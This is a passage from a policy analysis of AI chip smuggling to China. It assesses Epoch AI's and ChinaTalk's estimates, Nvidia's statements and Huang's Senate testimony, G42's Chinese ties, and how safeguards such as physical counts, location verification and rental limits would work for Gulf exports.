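Epoch AI counts only part of the alleged smuggling in its estimate. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers reached China, as did anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then reduces the total by about 20 per cent to allow for inaccurate reporting. Using the middle of each range, this leaves about 153,000 H100 equivalents.

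The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has been discovered. Nobody has measured this rate for AI chips. Epoch AI chose a median of 25 per cent, influenced by estimates that investigators detect 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals.

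| Assumed detection rate | Total implied by 153,000 H100e of discounted cases |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.5 million |
| 25 per cent | 610,000 |
| 60 per cent | 255,000 |
| 80 per cent | 190,000 |

The estimate in the 25 per cent row is fairly close to the median of 530,000 from Epoch AI's full simulation for this method. Epoch AI's text gives a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent. The median detection rate is about the same in both, so the discrepancy affects the low end of the smuggling estimate far more than the middle.

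A single detection rate for every kind of scheme is hard to defend. If 25 per cent of smuggling were detected, the undetected amount would be three times the detected amount, or about 460,000 H100e. That would require four more schemes the size of Company-1's, or a very large number of small ones. Orders worth billions of dollars attract attention from auditors, suppliers and journalists, so large schemes are probably detected more often than small ones. If so, scaling up from two very large cases overstates the total.

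However, cases keep emerging. Prosecutors announced the Earthmade arrest five months after Epoch AI published. If Earthmade's roughly 1,070 servers held eight chips each, the case would add about 8,600 chips, equivalent to 3 per cent of Epoch AI's list. One case of that size is consistent with either a high or a low detection rate.

### Why agreement between the estimates is weak confirmation

The three recent medians are not independent, so their similarity is less reassuring. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS. Epoch AI's resale method uses CNAS's ranges for sellers and sales, and both CNAS and Epoch AI drew on the same press investigations from 2024. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both relied on the Financial Times report and the Super Micro indictment. That one indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

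The one outside check on ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate is of limited help. A companion article estimated China's total computing power from what its AI models need and, like ChinaTalk's count of chips, arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. But smuggled chips make up only a sixth of that total, so doubling them would still leave it within ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

Epoch AI's two methods may also count some of the same servers. Many of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China came from Super Micro, in the same months when Company-1 was allegedly sending Super Micro servers there. Epoch AI averages the two estimates instead of adding them, so no server is counted twice in the total, but any overlap makes the methods less useful as checks on each other.

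Averaging the two methods also narrowed the final range. Its low end is 290,000, compared with 180,000 for the diversion method and 230,000 for the resale method. The narrower range would be justified if the errors in the two methods were unrelated, but reporters' mistakes about the market could affect both. Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, but its own ranges do not support that much confidence.

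The total is still more likely to be in the hundreds of thousands of H100e than in the tens of thousands. By Epoch AI's conversion, the three months of sales that the Financial Times reported amount to about 44,000 H100e on their own. There is too little evidence to choose between 300,000 and a million.

None of these totals includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and use remotely. ChinaTalk estimated those separately at about 1,026,000 H100e, more than twice its figure for smuggled chips, but calls this the most uncertain part of its work. If the estimate is even roughly right, Chinese companies obtained more computing power by renting than by smuggling.

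None of the estimates gives a figure for the Gulf. Grunewald and Fist estimated how many cloud companies might be fronts by counting companies in Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Epoch AI names no Gulf company in its list of cases, and it scales up the total to include undetected chips without assigning them to any country. The 2023 CNAS paper recommended that Washington encourage nine countries, including the UAE, to verify end users. This suggests concern about smuggling through the UAE but is not evidence that it happened.

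### Nvidia's position

Nvidia knows more about where its chips are than any outside researcher, but in 2024 it told The New York Times that it could not track products after selling them. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had long insisted there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Nvidia added that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition", because it provides service and support only for authorised products. The lack of support is a reason to expect smuggled chips to be less useful than their H100e total implies, but distributors were charging about 50 per cent above the American price, which suggests that people were still buying them.

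In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stopped denying that the company's chips had reached China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he admitted some had ended up there after 11 hours of questioning in Congress. On 3 December he publicly told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

The hearing also raised doubts about the earlier denials. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want some of the chips in its data centres looked into, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. By the following month, when the Financial Times published Nvidia's "no evidence" position, Nvidia had at least one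 serious reason for suspicion. Refusing an inspection does not prove diversion, however, and Huang said Nvidia had still found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify sales to China, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

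In his written statement to the committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". This wording does not cover customers whom Nvidia suspected but had not investigated. Grunewald and Fist point out that US law gives exporters little reason to investigate, because they face criminal penalties only for wilful violations.

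## How the Gulf terms stand up to the evidence

As of early December 2026, no major public case involves AI chips diverted through the UAE or Saudi Arabia. This is weak evidence that the two countries are safe, mainly because they have had few chips to divert. By July 2026 G42 had only its first batch, and Humain had received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, according to Just Security. If charges took about two years, as in the Earthmade case, a scheme involving the first Humain chips would not reach court until the end of 2027. Smugglers also had easier routes through countries that, unlike the Gulf states, could generally receive the chips without a licence.

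Investigators may also have missed cases. The Hao Global scheme operated inside the United States, where enforcement is more active than abroad. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, asked in The Wire China, "how many more like them are there?"

### G42's Chinese ties and its security programme

The most serious public allegation against a Gulf AI company concerns software. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that, according to US intelligence from 2022, G42 had supplied technology to Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company under US sanctions. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a think-tank brief, describes the technology as flight software that improved China's air-to-air missiles, and argues that the newspaper's report should slow chip exports to the Gulf. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on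 chip exports to the UAE* (2026).

Middle East Eye notes that the report relied on two sources. No clear public evidence shows that the transfer was illegal or that G42 knew how Huawei would use the software. The alleged transfer involved no AI chips and happened before G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers, so it is a reason for caution about the company but doesn't show that chips leaked.

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had long-standing business in China. The Wire China reports that Pegasus, a company linked to Xiao, opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015 and signed an agreement with Huawei in 2017. The Biden administration considered putting G42 on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters generally need a licence to supply with controlled goods.

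In late 2023, G42 said it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao said (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company the following April. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025), the US government made removing the Chinese hardware a condition of that investment. White House adviser Tarun Chhabra called the deal a "positive development" because it pushed Huawei out (Fortune, 2024). The episode is fairly good evidence that Washington can use access to American technology to change what G42 buys.

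The financial break was less complete. G42 gave up its stakes in Chinese firms such as ByteDance, TikTok's owner. But Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports that the stakes went to a new investment vehicle controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, who also controls G42. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report from 2026, cites reporting that suggests G42 was trying to obscure its ties to Beijing. The ByteDance shares give G42's chairman a financial interest in a company that needs a great deal of computing power, though owning them does not itself move any chips.

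G42 describes its security as "gold-standard". Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42's data centres use only Western hardware, encrypt their computing systems and keep them physically separate from cameras and cooling equipment. G42 screens customers, staff and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the sites. It also monitors computing loads for signs that a customer is training a very large model.

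Many of these measures protect G42 from hackers and spies. Encryption and separate cooling systems would not stop an owner who decided to ship servers to China. Customer screening and load monitoring are more relevant because they could reveal a Chinese tenant, but G42 carries them out itself.

In February 2026 G42 announced an "Assurance Compute Framework" as part of Pax Silica, a State Department programme to secure the AI supply chain. The Senate Democrats object that this lets G42 help define the standards for its own purchases. The objection is reasonable if Washington uses the framework in place of its own inspections. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, disputes the criticism and says the UAE's new export status will strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

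Gulf buyers other than G42 also have Chinese connections. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* urges American officials to ask what the UAE is doing about its other technology companies. Lawfare reports that the Emirati government's online services platform, TAMM, runs on Tencent's cloud and that Huawei's cloud business is helping the Saudi government build a data platform. Since July, Emirati government agencies have been able to receive advanced chips with no licence and no expiry date, so their suppliers deserve as much scrutiny as G42's.

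### The argument that Gulf chips are hard to divert

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the best-known case that the smuggling risk is low in June 2025. He said that chips come in "server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons", though people talk as if smugglers could carry chips in a briefcase. Alper (2025), in *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*, also quotes him as saying that it is "very easy" to verify that the chips are in the right place.

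The Gulf has other advantages. Most of the chips would go to a few well-known operators. Under a preliminary agreement of May 2025, the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Both Gulf states would also lose a lot if the US cut them off, because they cannot get comparable chips in quantity from anyone else. G42's exemption lapses in April 2027 unless the US government acts.

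The argument about weight is the weakest part of this case. Smugglers can move a rack in pieces, and logistics companies routinely handle heavy freight. In the Super Micro case, a logistics company allegedly repacked servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars into unmarked boxes. Verification is also not easy when the owner is trying to deceive the inspector, as Company-1 allegedly did with its replicas. At Megaspeed, about 50,000 chips are still unaccounted for.

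G42 and Humain differ from Company-1 in important ways. Company-1 allegedly lacked the space to use what it bought, whereas satellite images show construction at G42's main campus. G42 and Humain also have state backing and access to oil money, so they have less to gain from reselling chips, and they cannot close down after profiting heavily from smuggling, as a reseller can.

Megaspeed is a closer comparison, because it too was a large cloud company with real data centres and a direct relationship with Nvidia. Being a major customer is not much reassurance either, since Company-1 was Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer in the 2024 financial year, according to Fortune (2026). State backing could even make diversion harder to detect, because American inspectors would need the cooperation of the government that owns the company they were inspecting.

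The war with Iran could make inspections harder. Just Security reports that it has almost certainly slowed construction in the UAE, and that strikes put Amazon's servers there and in Bahrain out of action from early March. If chips arrive before their buildings are ready, they go into storage, where inspectors cannot expect to see them running. Someone who diverted chips could also claim that missiles had destroyed them. Nobody has alleged that either has happened, but inspectors need a way to account for idle and destroyed chips.

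### How each safeguard would have performed

**Approved buyers.** A list of approved buyers works well against obvious fronts such as Janford Realtor. The UAE list would also have blocked Hao Global's sales to unlisted customers if the seller had told the truth about them. But Hsu falsified shipping papers, and a smuggler could as easily name G42 as the end user without its knowledge. To prevent this, sellers would have to confirm each order with the listed company. A list is least useful against a company like Megaspeed, which might well have qualified for it.

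**Reporting.** Regular reports would let officials compare purchases with a buyer's power supply and floor space. This could have exposed Company-1 early, although the company allegedly forged the relevant documents. Mohammed Soliman, in a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, favours the Gulf sales but asks Commerce to publish its security and reporting requirements so that companies can plan for them. Under the July and November rules, exporters must file monthly reports when they use the November exemption to sell to an American company's data centre in Singapore, but not when they sell to the same company in Abu Dhabi.

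**Physical counts.** A complete count would have revealed the Megaspeed gap, and inspectors do not need to examine every server to find a large loss. Suppose that 2 per cent of a company's servers are missing and an inspector picks 150 from the inventory at random. Each pick has a 98 per cent chance of being a server that is present, so the chance of missing the problem entirely is:

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5 per cent

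If 37 per cent were missing, as at Megaspeed, checking only ten would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one gap.

These odds assume that the inspector can recognise a genuine server. If replicas replace the missing 2 per cent and the inspector spots a replica only half the time, the chance of finding nothing in 150 checks rises to about 22 per cent. If the replicas are always convincing, the inspector will find nothing, however large the sample. A better check than reading serial numbers would be to switch on each sampled server and have its chips answer a random challenge using secret keys stored inside them, which a replica could not do.

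**Location verification** uses a technical method to show roughly where a chip is. In the most practical version, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A cheat can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

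In practice, internet routes are indirect and equipment adds delays, so the method may only establish the country or region. That would often be enough to distinguish the Gulf from China, because even the nearest part of China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, which means a round trip of at least 20 milliseconds. But the method could not show whether G42 had passed a server to another company in the same city.

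Location verification would probably have exposed Company-1's replicas, because they could not have responded to location checks. It would probably also have narrowed the search for Megaspeed's missing chips. It works only if the owner must keep chips connected and explain any that stop responding, since smugglers can leave stolen chips offline. It also fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key.

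Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind, initially for Blackwell chips. The July rule does not require Emirati buyers to use it. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location verification for exported advanced chips. In November 2026 lawmakers were still pushing to include it in the annual defence bill, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026).

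### The possible scale of a Gulf leak

The November 2025 approvals give a rough idea of how much a leak could matter. A GB300 has roughly 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100, so 35,000 GB300s equal about 87,500 H100e. The table compares two hypothetical losses with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025. The 37 per cent loss uses Megaspeed's alleged rate. Commerce did not say whether a "GB300" means one GPU, as assumed here, or Nvidia's two-GPU unit, which would double the totals.

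| Share of one company's 35,000 GB300s lost | If each has one GPU | If each has two GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 8,750 H100e, 1.3 per cent of the median | 17,500 H100e, 2.7 per cent |
| 37 per cent | About 32,400 H100e, 5 per cent | About 64,800 H100e, 10 per cent |

These examples are not forecasts, but they suggest that even a serious leak from one of the 2025 approvals would add modestly to what China has already obtained. A leak under the larger plans could add much more. If the UAE imported 500,000 chips of this type in a year and lost a tenth of them, the loss would equal 125,000 H100e, about a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in all of 2025.

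### The dispute over treating the Gulf and Southeast Asia differently

Within about four months of easing the rules for the UAE, the administration tightened them for four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. Its reasons for easing the UAE rules in July were mostly about the alliance. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited Emirati help in the war with Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's own system for controlling sensitive trade. Sacks has long argued that refusing to sell to Gulf countries would "push them into the arms of China". In March 2026 he said that sales to the UAE had helped make American technology the dominant standard (Combs 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*).

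A commentary in ChinaTalk disputes that China would fill the gap. China has too few AI chips for its own needs, so every chip it sent to the Gulf would leave one fewer at home. This argument is strong while the shortage lasts, but it does not address Sacks's concern about Huawei's position several years from now.

The Just Security commentary finds no new Emirati security commitments to Washington in return, and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. It predicts that Saudi Arabia and Israel will ask for the same treatment. It also notes that G42's royal owner has financial ties to President Trump's family through a cryptocurrency company. The Senate Democrats go further and raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Their evidence is largely a sequence of investments and favourable decisions, which justifies an investigation but does not prove that the investments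 led to the decisions.

The evidence for singling out Southeast Asia is stronger, since several prosecutions involve routes through Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. But Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the November rule gives no country-by-country evidence. None of the major public cases involves a route through Brazil or Indonesia. Singapore's government replied that it has a strong rule of law and does not condone companies using the country to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026).

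The two policies are less contradictory than they look, because most Emirati companies still need a licence. The main difference is that Washington exempted G42, Core42 and the Emirati government by name but offered no local company in Southeast Asia a similar exemption. The record of known cases can justify more caution about Malaysia, but not the removal of checks from G42, because the Gulf's record is short and the licences themselves may have helped keep it clean.

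### Remote access as the larger Gulf risk

For a large Gulf cloud company, renting computing power to Chinese customers would be simpler than smuggling. Renting brings in regular income, and the chips stay where inspectors expect to find them. If G42 rented out a tenth of its 35,000 GB300s, the Chinese customers would gain the same 8,750 H100e as in the smuggling example, and neither a physical count nor location verification would reveal it. According to the Senate Democrats, Biden officials worried before the approvals that China might gain access to Emirati data centres and use them to develop weapons.

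The November rule is the main safeguard here. Its threshold is equivalent to about 300 GB300s, and a tenth of G42's chips, if rented to Chinese firms, would be more than eleven times that number. The rule is aimed at chip rental. The Council on Foreign Relations says there is "ample evidence" that Chinese firms used shell companies to rent advanced chips from Southeast Asian cloud providers. The rule would not have stopped any of the prosecuted smuggling schemes, because those moved hardware.

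Shell companies could also weaken the new rule. The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows about its customers, and a Chinese buyer can rent computing power through a company registered in Dubai or London. An operator can also spread Chinese customers across unconnected sites so that each site stays below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether their data centres count as linked, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers. To enforce the limit in the Gulf, BIS would need to know who owns the customers and how much computing power each uses. G42 says it already screens customers and monitors their use, but the July rule does not require it to share those records with BIS.
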